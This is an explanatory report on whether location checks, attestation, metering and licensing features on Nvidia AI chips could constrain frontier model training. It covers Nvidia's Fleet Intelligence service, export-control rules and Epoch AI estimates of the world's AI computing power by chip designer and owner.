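# Whether governance features on Nvidia chips alone would constrain frontier AI training

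## What can governance features on an AI chip do?

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models in data centres. A governance feature is a function in the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) or its supporting software that lets an outside party verify or limit where the chip is or what its owner does with it. Governments want such features mainly to enforce export controls. Researchers who study AI risk also want to use them to enforce rules on how developers train the largest models. Nvidia, an American company, is the obvious place to start because it sells the most AI chips, but a requirement that applied only to Nvidia would not cover the AI chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design.

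### Chips, clusters and H100-equivalents

Five companies design most of the world's AI chips: Nvidia, Google (the TPU), Amazon (Trainium), AMD (Instinct) and China's Huawei (Ascend). Nvidia's best-known generations are Hopper, which includes the H100 (2022), and Blackwell (late 2024). Nvidia and AMD call their chips GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Most of these companies outsource manufacturing, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that estimates the world's computing power. Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

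A frontier training run, meaning one that uses about as much computing power as the largest of its time, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together. Operators mount the chips in racks (Nvidia's most popular Blackwell rack holds 72) and join the racks with fast network switches. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and computes corrections to it, called gradients, from its own share of the data. The groups then average their gradients, update the model and move on to the next share. Because this exchange happens over and over, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats fast links between chips as a key requirement for frontier training, and some proposals would limit those links instead of the chips. A feature on a single chip can report only that chip's part of the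 job, so someone has to add up the parts.

AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one, while Epoch AI puts the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, at only 0.26. These figures compare peak speeds and leave out memory and the links between chips, which also affect how fast a real job runs. The counts of chips sold are estimates, and most of their 90% ranges span a factor of about two.

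### Four kinds of feature

Location verification is any check that a chip is in the location stated by its owner or export licence. In the common design, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs it with a private key stored inside it, and the server checks the signature and times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. For example, a chip that replies in ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area. An owner can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but can't make the chip's own reply arrive sooner than light allows. The check depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that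 anyone who extracts the key can fake the location, for example with a device that stays in the approved country and answers for a chip that has left.

A location check only shows that a chip has moved or stopped responding, and an official then has to act. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a stricter version, geolocking, in which the chip restricts its own operation in a forbidden place. Neither version shows what the chip is computing or for whom.

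Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and software state. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 already has the basic parts: keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, a start-up sequence that verifies signed firmware, and signed reports for another processor to check. Researchers would like to extend the proof from the software to the workload. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which an operator who loads a job declares whether it is training or inference (running a finished model) and which parts of memory hold the model's weights and the training data. The chip's security hardware backs the resulting certificate. The paper warns of clusters that mix chips that follow the protocol with chips that lack it. If only Nvidia had to build the protocol in, every other maker's chips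 would lack it by default.

Metering counts the operations that a chip performs. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but regulators currently depend on developers' own figures. The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic on its links. Engineers added them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them, so Ansari thinks they would be adequate for cooperative companies but weak against anyone else. Stronger designs place the meter in tamper-resistant circuitry or in a guarded second processor that handles all the chip's traffic.

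A plain meter only reports how much computing a chip has done, while a meter with a cap halts the chip at a set total. A developer can get round either by splitting the job. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, but its makers could in theory have passed the work off as 58 separate runs of 10^22 each, according to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites. Work on chips without meters isn't counted at all. Better methods of training across distant sites would make the total even harder to add up. O'Gara and colleagues expect those methods to weaken workload attestation and limits on cluster size the most, and to matter less for location checks and licences, which act on each chip separately.

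A licence makes computation conditional on permission. In the version that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out, a regulator or treaty body grants each chip a quota of operations, and the chip shuts down or slows severely once it has used them up, until its owner obtains a new licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a design at the level of circuits:

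1. Thousands of small "security blocks" sit across the chip, each in control of some minor but necessary piece of logic. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero.
2. A block generates a random number and sends it out. The authority signs that number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit, and raises its allowance.
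4. Each operation lowers the allowance. At zero, the logic halts.

The default is off because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Petrie estimates that each block needs 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari finds this transistor budget tight once engineers add defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

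Nvidia rejects the idea. *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) quotes a company statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which Nvidia says hackers would find a way to use. The objection has some merit. In Petrie's scheme, a thief with the signing keys could license any chip, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable all the chips. Petrie would reduce these risks, but not remove them, by requiring several parties to sign together, using different keys for different batches and keeping backups in several places.

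### How ready the features are

Ansari sorts hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering work but no fundamental research), requires R&D (plausible, but with no working prototype) and speculative. Most currently deployable mechanisms, such as cloud billing records, power readings, inspections and export controls, work from outside the chip, while features on the chip itself rank lower.

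| Feature | Ansari's rating | Possible on existing chips | Needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Near-term in software; R&D for tamper-resistant versions | Delay checks through a software or firmware update | Strong protection of the key |
| Attestation | Near-term for commercial uses; R&D for workloads and for hostile states | Proof of identity and firmware | Protection against physical attack; probably encryption on the links between chips |
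| Metering | R&D | Adapted debugging counters | Tamper-resistant meters |
| Licences | R&D; remote shutdown politically speculative | A firmware version, open to physical attack at single points | Petrie's security blocks |

The political issue in the last row is sovereignty, because few governments would willingly fill their data centres with chips that a foreign authority can turn off.

Nvidia is already moving to use one of the easier features in the table. In late November 2026 it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software to combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). On-chip metering, one of the harder features, would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, then another four years before enough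 of the chips in use have it.

The second figure may be too pessimistic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the latest two years of sales make up 84% of all the computing power ever sold, so a feature in every new chip would spread fast. But older chips would remain useful for some time, since Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip's release. Scher and Thiergart suggest two ways to shorten the wait. Inspectors could start visiting data centres straight away to count chips, and engineers could probably design and test one kind of guarded add-on processor for existing chips in under two years.

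### Denial, delay and visibility

"Constrain" can mean at least three things here, and a feature may achieve one but not the others. Denial means no frontier training run is possible without governed chips. Delay means a run without them comes later or costs more. Visibility means a run cannot stay hidden.

Denial is the most demanding. It requires both a feature that can stop a chip (a licence, a cap or a geolock) and a shortage of chips without one. High coverage (the share of relevant computing power that sits on chips with a working governance feature) does not guarantee such a shortage. By the end of 2025, the designers that Epoch AI tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If nine-tenths of that had carried a working licence feature, the remaining two million would still have been enough for twenty clusters of 100,000 H100s, roughly the size that O'Gara and colleagues gave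 in 2025 for frontier training. Denial would then have depended on whether a single developer could obtain enough of those two million and link them together.

The length of the delay depends partly on how many ungoverned chips a developer can get. With only half as many as it wants, it needs about twice as long for the same training run, other things being equal. It also needs time and money for porting, which means adapting software written for one maker's chips to run well on another's. Features that only provide information can also cause delay if a supplier or government cuts off a customer because of what they reveal.

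Location checks, attestation and meters can all help show where chips are or how they are used, without being able to stop anything. It is hard to make this information complete. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could show its compliance by accounting for its chips' hours until too few remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Chips without the feature add unexplained hours, which inspectors, power readings or informants would have to account for.

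### Three developers

A leading US laboratory buys enough computing power to deal with several chipmakers at once. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's TPUs as well as Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that two data centres Amazon runs largely for Anthropic held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Governance features on Nvidia chips alone seem unlikely to prevent such a company from training frontier models, though how much they could delay it is an open question. Location checks would add little, because the locations of Anthropic's main data centres are public. Outsiders know much less about what it trains there, which is what attestation and metering would address.

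A new entrant that rents its chips is less able to switch to another chipmaker. It takes whatever chips its cloud company has available, and it may not have the engineers to port its software to other hardware. The cloud company is often a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips). Any constraint would reach the entrant through this supplier, which holds the chips and so would run the location checks and apply for the licences. The supplier has billing records even if the chips have no governance features. But as Ansari notes, a customer can divide its work among several suppliers, so that none of them has a record of all of it.

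A developer in a country under US export controls, mainly China, can use domestic chips, which features on Nvidia's hardware don't affect. It can also use smuggled chips, which made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate. Location verification applies directly to these. Or it can rent Nvidia chips in a third country. A chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese customer passes every location check because it is where its export licence requires it to be.

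The US government has tried to close that last route by law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, says in its statement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule should keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19, 2026 and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To enforce it, officials have to know who the customer is and how much computing that customer uses. A meter could help measure the computing, but the customer's name has to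 come from the data centre's own records.

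## What do Nvidia's chips and software already verify?

Nvidia's newer chips can already prove their identity and which firmware they run. A free Nvidia service has also reported their location since 2026. How much an outsider can trust that location depends on how the service measures it and who controls the reporting software.

### Distance from delay

The best-developed method is delay-based location verification, in which a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number and times its signed reply. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Long-distance internet traffic mostly travels through glass fibre, where light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds and signing takes at least *p* milliseconds, the chip is within 100 × (*t* − *p*) kilometres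 of the landmark. A round trip of one millisecond, with no allowance for signing, therefore puts the chip within 100 kilometres. Radio signals travel at almost the full speed of light, so a more cautious limit would be 150 kilometres. The allowance *p* has to be the shortest signing time anyone could achieve. If it is one millisecond too long, the calculated distance is 100 kilometres too short and the chip may be farther away.

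Real networks make the circle bigger, because cables take detours and traffic waits at routers. Suppose a data centre is 50 kilometres from the landmark, so that light needs half a millisecond for the round trip, and the network adds another four milliseconds. The landmark measures 4.5 milliseconds, which places the chip only within 450 kilometres. Whether that is precise enough depends on the chip's location. A circle of that size around Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore and part of Sumatra, but the reply still rules out China, because the Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres away. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so the same reply there could not rule out China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes one remedy, which is to put many landmarks near the countries where diversion (the movement of exported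 chips to a forbidden place or user) is most likely.

Subtracting a typical network delay would give a tighter estimate of a chip's location, but it is risky because, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, fast private lines can make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Such a line can't exceed the speed of light, but it can be faster than the ordinary connection that the estimate assumed. An adversary who took over a landmark could also falsify the measurements directly.

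The method also works only on chips that are installed, switched on and connected. A chip in a shipping container or a warehouse can't reply, so nobody would detect diversion at that stage. If a chip stops replying later, it is hard to tell whether it was diverted or broke. In a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45% a year needed replacing because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 450 chips a year to faults. Someone has to follow up on chips that stop replying, either by visiting or, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, by giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a chip with a particular serial number to a nearby US embassy or similar office.

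Cost is a minor obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They report that a rudimentary version already works on the H100, and they say the method could be in place within about a year.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

A location check is only as secure as the chip's key. According to Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Nvidia did not design the system that holds its chips' keys to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They propose identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences, which an owner can't copy out of it as a string of digits.

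To fingerprint a GPU, the test program makes its many parallel processing units race to add one to a shared counter over many rounds, and records the value each unit reads. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip. A starting number, called a seed, sets the delays and picks which thread in each unit takes part, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for a large set of seeds. Afterwards, a landmark would send one unused seed at a time, compare the answer with the record and time the reply. Because each seed is used only once, the owner can't replay an old answer after moving the chip.

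Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify which chip produced the other two by finding the closest match. Matching a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised that to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

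These are good results for a first attempt on 24 chips, but identifying chips in a real fleet would be much harder. An error rate of 1.2% would produce 1,200 wrong identifications in each check of 100,000 chips, and a larger fleet would also contain more near-twins. The confidence interval for the paired method still includes an error rate of 1.5%. Tee and Happel haven't yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up, lose power or travel. They also haven't shown that an adversary couldn't simulate a chip or speed up the program.

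Timing may be the biggest problem. The experiment tested only identification and did not locate any chips. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, during which light could travel 580,000 kilometres through fibre. To keep the error in distance below 1,000 kilometres, the landmark's estimate of the running time would have to be accurate to within ten milliseconds, or about a third of one percent. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres.

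Registration would also take time. Checking a chip once a day for four years would use up about 1,460 seeds, and at eight recorded runs per seed, registration would take more than nine hours per chip before it shipped. For chips already sold, someone would first have to confirm each chip's identity. But unlike new security circuits, the method needs only software, so it could run on existing chips.

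### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built a location feature and demonstrated it privately. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (The Standard) cites sources who said the feature would be an optional software update that uses the security functions of Nvidia's chips together with time delay. Nvidia then announced a monitoring service that customers could choose to install, and stressed that it could read data from the chips but not change how they run. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, and its early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

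Nvidia offers the service for free and markets it mainly as a way to keep expensive machines working. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent sends readings of power, temperature, memory, utilisation, faults and network links to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees them on a dashboard. The agent's code is open source, so customers can check what it sends.

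The service also performs attestation once a day or on request. The agent collects firmware measurements from the chip, which the chip signs with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A second Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. At general release, Nvidia supported this check only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Customers could monitor Hopper chips such as the H100 but not attest them through the service, even though the H100 has the basic parts for attestation. Nvidia later extended monitoring to even older generations.

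The inventory report is the most useful output for export control. Nvidia's technical documentation page *Get inventory report* lists its fields, which include country, city, latitude and longitude, internet address, serial numbers and the result of the attestation check. The page doesn't explain how the location is determined. A signed and timed reply would tie the location to a particular chip. Looking up the server's internet address would fill in the same location fields, but an owner can make traffic appear to come from another country. A report based on that lookup would give strong evidence of a chip's identity but weak evidence of its location.

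Customers can download the report with Nvidia's digital signature, a version meant for audits and regulatory compliance. Nvidia says a valid signature proves that its service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't prove that the file is complete, because a customer can filter the report by date, site, group or tag before downloading it. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide also shows that the site and group labels come from the customer's own agent. An auditor therefore needs a separate list of the chips the customer bought. Nvidia and its resellers should be able to supply most of it from their sales records.

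Customers can also leave the service off. They enrol each server themselves, and Nvidia's *Usage* guide gives a single command that removes a server's credentials, after which it sends nothing more until someone enrols it again. Removed servers still appear in the inventory reports, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, but the service has no record of servers that were never enrolled. Smugglers have no reason to install the agent, so the service can expose a diversion only when somebody notices that chips are missing.

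### The requirement of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so they could verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress the next day about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the policy departs from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

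The requirement makes an optional program a condition of doing business with Nvidia. The agent is no harder to remove than before, but a neocloud that removes it now risks its relationship with its main supplier. Nvidia set no start date or penalty when it announced the requirement, so the size of that risk is unclear. Some companies may welcome the tool anyway. Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt it if that helped customers get approval for chips.

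Nvidia's statement put current coverage at over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 includes Nvidia's rivals, so comparing the two takes an assumption about Nvidia's share. If Nvidia had sold only half of the total, and if each enrolled chip were as fast as an H100, the coverage of Nvidia's own chips would be

100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1%.

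The result falls towards 0.5% if Nvidia's share is larger, and doubles if the enrolled chips were on average twice as fast as an H100. But the total is nearly a year old, and if sales have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, the total has since more than doubled, which would lower the result. Fleet Intelligence therefore probably covered about 1% of Nvidia's computing power, or less, when Nvidia announced the requirement.

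Coverage will rise as neoclouds comply, but how far depends on how many chips they hold, and Nvidia hasn't published that number. The requirement leaves out American neoclouds, the large general cloud companies and firms that own chips for their own use, so it doesn't cover the main data centres of the leading US laboratories. It targets the narrower problem of foreign cloud companies that buy chips legally and then pass them on.

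For that purpose, even an imperfect check could help. Suppose a neocloud buys 5,000 chips and sends 2,000 to China. If Nvidia compares the serial numbers it sold with those enrolled, it will see the gap. The neocloud would then have to explain the gap, fake the missing chips' replies or accept an inspection. Without that comparison, it could enrol only the 3,000 chips it kept and give the auditor a valid signed report.

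### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry has been less confident in public than Nvidia apparently was in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

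Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) quotes Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm it.

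Expert opinion and Nvidia's own actions support the sponsor's memory of a private conversation, which would be weak evidence on its own. Foster, the sponsor, is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. He had earlier told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Nvidia was showing its location feature to people privately before the association wrote its letter, and eight months after the letter it made a location tool compulsory for some customers.

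"Infeasible" therefore looks like the wrong word for a basic check on chips whose owners cooperate. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has published a trial of location verification across a large commercial fleet or against a well-funded owner trying to defeat it. The association's objection would carry more weight against a law that immediately required verification to withstand such an owner.

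### Location checks and training

None of these checks limits training. A neocloud could rent 10,000 verified chips to one developer for a frontier training run, and the chips would still pass every check.

The service's other readings are more directly relevant to training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them kept busy for 90 days could perform at most about 8 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the 10^25 at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. An auditor could therefore use utilisation records to establish that a cluster had been busy enough for a large training run, but not whether it was training a model or serving one to users. The records also come from software on a server that the operator controls. Nvidia's signed report covers the inventory, and the audits it has announced cover identity and location.

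Foster wants to go further and, according to Newsroom America, intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. He had already described to Reuters a rule that would prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence, which would require the kind of kill switch that Nvidia rejects.

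## How much of the world's AI compute comes from Nvidia?

Nvidia's chips made up about 65% of the AI computing power that the largest chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs about 18%. Even if an Nvidia-only requirement put a working governance feature on every Nvidia chip, about a third of that computing power would still be on chips without one.

### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

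Chip companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by splitting its reported revenue among chip models and dividing by an estimated average price. Epoch AI puts spending on the B300, a Blackwell model, at about $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At roughly $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the total is 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.16 million to 1.61 million.

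Counting Google's chips takes more guesswork because Epoch AI has to estimate both what Google pays Broadcom, the American company that supplies its TPUs, and what each chip costs. The figures for Amazon are the weakest. In 2026 Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after accounting for volumes that Amazon had disclosed.

The table sums Epoch AI's January 2026 quarterly estimates through the last quarter with complete data. The final column scales Trainium2 down to match the later count.

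| Designer | H100-equivalents sold, 2022 to September 2025 | Share | Share with fewer Trainium2 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 million | 64% | 67% |
| Google | 2.8 million | 17% | 18% |
| Amazon | 1.5 million | 9% | 6% |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.6 million | 3% | 4% |

Nvidia appears to hold a majority even allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. For its share to fall to half, the rivals' combined total would have to be 1.8 times the estimate, with no matching error in Nvidia's own figure. An error that large is beyond Epoch AI's usual margin, and Nvidia's figure is the one Epoch AI trusts most.

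The data leave out some custom chips, which makes Nvidia's share look slightly too high. Microsoft and Meta design their own, though Epoch AI says they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. Broadcom also began shipping OpenAI's first custom chip in mid-2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

These figures also count chips when they are sold, and installing them takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

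### Stock and flow

The shares above cover all chips sold so far. Sales in a single quarter show where those shares are heading.

On a chart of Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's share of the flow appears to fall from 100% in early 2022 to a little over 60% two years later. Much of that fall is an artefact of when the data on other chip designers begin. Apart from one partial quarter, the data on Google's TPUs start in 2023. Google was already using TPUs before then, so Nvidia's true share was never 100%. The clearest break comes at the start of 2024, when the addition of data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei cuts Nvidia's share from 84% to 62% in a single quarter. Counting only Nvidia and Google, Nvidia's share fell from 84% to 82% that quarter.

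Nvidia's share has not clearly declined since then. In each of the seven quarters from the start of 2024 to September 2025, Nvidia supplied between 61% and 65% of new computing power. Google's share rose from 13% to 20% over the same period, taken mostly from smaller designers, though the doubtful Amazon figures affect that comparison.

*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Epoch AI's Josh You (November 2026), estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Google was moving to faster chips.

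Nvidia sold about 2.4 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. If its sales kept pace with the industry's growth of about 2.5-fold a year, it sold about 5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. The same extrapolation gives about 5.1 million for Broadcom's financial quarter, which ended in early August. By either estimate, Nvidia would have shipped between two and a half and three times as much computing power as Broadcom did in TPUs.

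Nvidia may have done worse than that. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July, and that growth across the industry may have slowed between generations. Even if Nvidia's sales only doubled over the year, to 4.7 million, TPU shipments were less than half that. The doubling in one quarter exaggerates Google's progress, because TPU shipments grew between 2.5-fold and threefold over the whole year, at most a little faster than the industry.

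A real loss of market share would show up in the stock quickly. Suppose Nvidia starts with 65% of the stock and supplies only half of all new chips for a year in which the stock triples. Its share at the end of the year is

(0.65 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 3 = 55%.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that almost 4 million of those came from TPUs. Nvidia supplied most of the computing power at the other four companies.

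Microsoft is Nvidia's largest customer and accounted for about 21% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. It also buys from AMD. Amazon, whose fleet is more mixed, accounted for about 9% of that revenue and also has its own Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s on the lower count.

The ownership figures are less certain than the sales figures. Nvidia says roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five biggest customers, but doesn't disclose each one's share. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what Microsoft and Meta say they spend on buildings and equipment. That check works poorly for Google and Amazon, because both also spend heavily on their own chips.

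Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. By then, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 0.7 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 0.4 million that Nvidia had legally sold to China since 2022.

Smuggling could reverse that order. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 0.3 million and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Including these chips would raise Epoch's estimate of China's share of the stock from 5% to between 7% and 14%, and Nvidia chips would make up between half and three-quarters of China's total.

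A newer estimate falls in the same range. In October 2026, Epoch AI calculated from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on that work, states that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are slower models.

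### From market share to coverage

Coverage is the product of two fractions:

coverage = Nvidia's share of computing power × the share of Nvidia's computing power with a working feature.

When Nvidia announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds, Fleet Intelligence was on about 1% or less of Nvidia's computing power. Nvidia accounted for about 65% of the world's AI computing power, so Fleet Intelligence covered at most about 0.65% of the world total (0.65 × 0.01).

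The ownership data also allow a rough estimate of how much computing power the requirement could cover. The five big cloud companies own around 60% of Nvidia's computing power. Subtracting the American neocloud CoreWeave, the developer xAI and legal buyers in China leaves about a quarter for everyone else. If foreign neoclouds owned all of that quarter and every one of them complied, coverage would be 0.65 × 0.25, or about 16%. The real ceiling is lower, because the quarter includes smaller American neoclouds and companies such as Tesla. A second estimate comes from Nvidia's revenue from "sovereign AI", its term for projects to build up computing power in countries other than the United States, many of them run by local neoclouds. These projects brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, which would correspond to coverage of about 10%.

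A feature that needs new hardware starts with no coverage and spreads as new chips join the stock. If the stock multiplies by *g* each year and nobody retires old chips, after *t* years the chips sold since the start make up 1 − *g*^(−*t*) of the stock. Multiplying this fraction by Nvidia's share of new sales gives the feature's coverage. The table uses *g* = 3 because the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and it assumes every new Nvidia chip has the feature.

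| Time since the feature's introduction | New chips' share of the stock | Coverage if Nvidia supplies 65% of new chips | Coverage if Nvidia supplies 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 42% | 27% | 21% |
| 1 year | 67% | 43% | 33% |
| 2 years | 89% | 58% | 44% |
| 3 years | 96% | 63% | 48% |

Growth has slowed a little since. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that rate, if Nvidia's share were 65%, coverage would be 40% after one year and 55% after two.

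Within a couple of years, new chips from other designers replace old chips as the main gap in coverage. If the world's stock of AI compute triples each year, chips that predate the feature make up only 11% of it after two years, while new chips from other designers make up 31%.

The same growth makes the ungoverned part very large in absolute terms. If the world's stock of AI computing power is 1 when the feature is introduced, it is 9 two years later, and governed Nvidia chips make up 0.65 × 8 = 5.2 of that, or 58%. The remaining 3.8 of ungoverned computing power is nearly four times all the AI computing power that existed at the start.

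### Who holds the rest

Whether governing Nvidia's chips would constrain frontier training depends on who owns the other chips, as well as on Nvidia's 65% share of the total. At the end of 2025, chips from other makers amounted to about 7 million H100-equivalents. Google owned more than half of that compute, enough to fill almost forty clusters of 100,000 H100s, so governing Nvidia's chips would not have left it short. If 10,000 universities and companies had owned equal parts of the 7 million instead, Nvidia's share would still have been 65%, but each owner would have had only 700 H100-equivalents, far too few for a frontier training run alone. Governing Nvidia's chips would then have left every developer short.

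OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so data on chip ownership doesn't show how much computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using for research, training and serving their models in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (90% range) | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Nvidia |
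| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | TPU |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Trainium, TPU and Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Nvidia |

If all the compute at OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI is counted as Nvidia's, which slightly overstates it, Nvidia chips at those three companies supplied 3.4 million of the 6.1 million total H100-equivalents, or 55%. Anthropic had about half a million H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at one Amazon campus in Indiana. Nvidia's share of the total would have been 71% if all of Anthropic's other chips had been Nvidia's and DeepMind's mix of chips had matched Google's as a whole.

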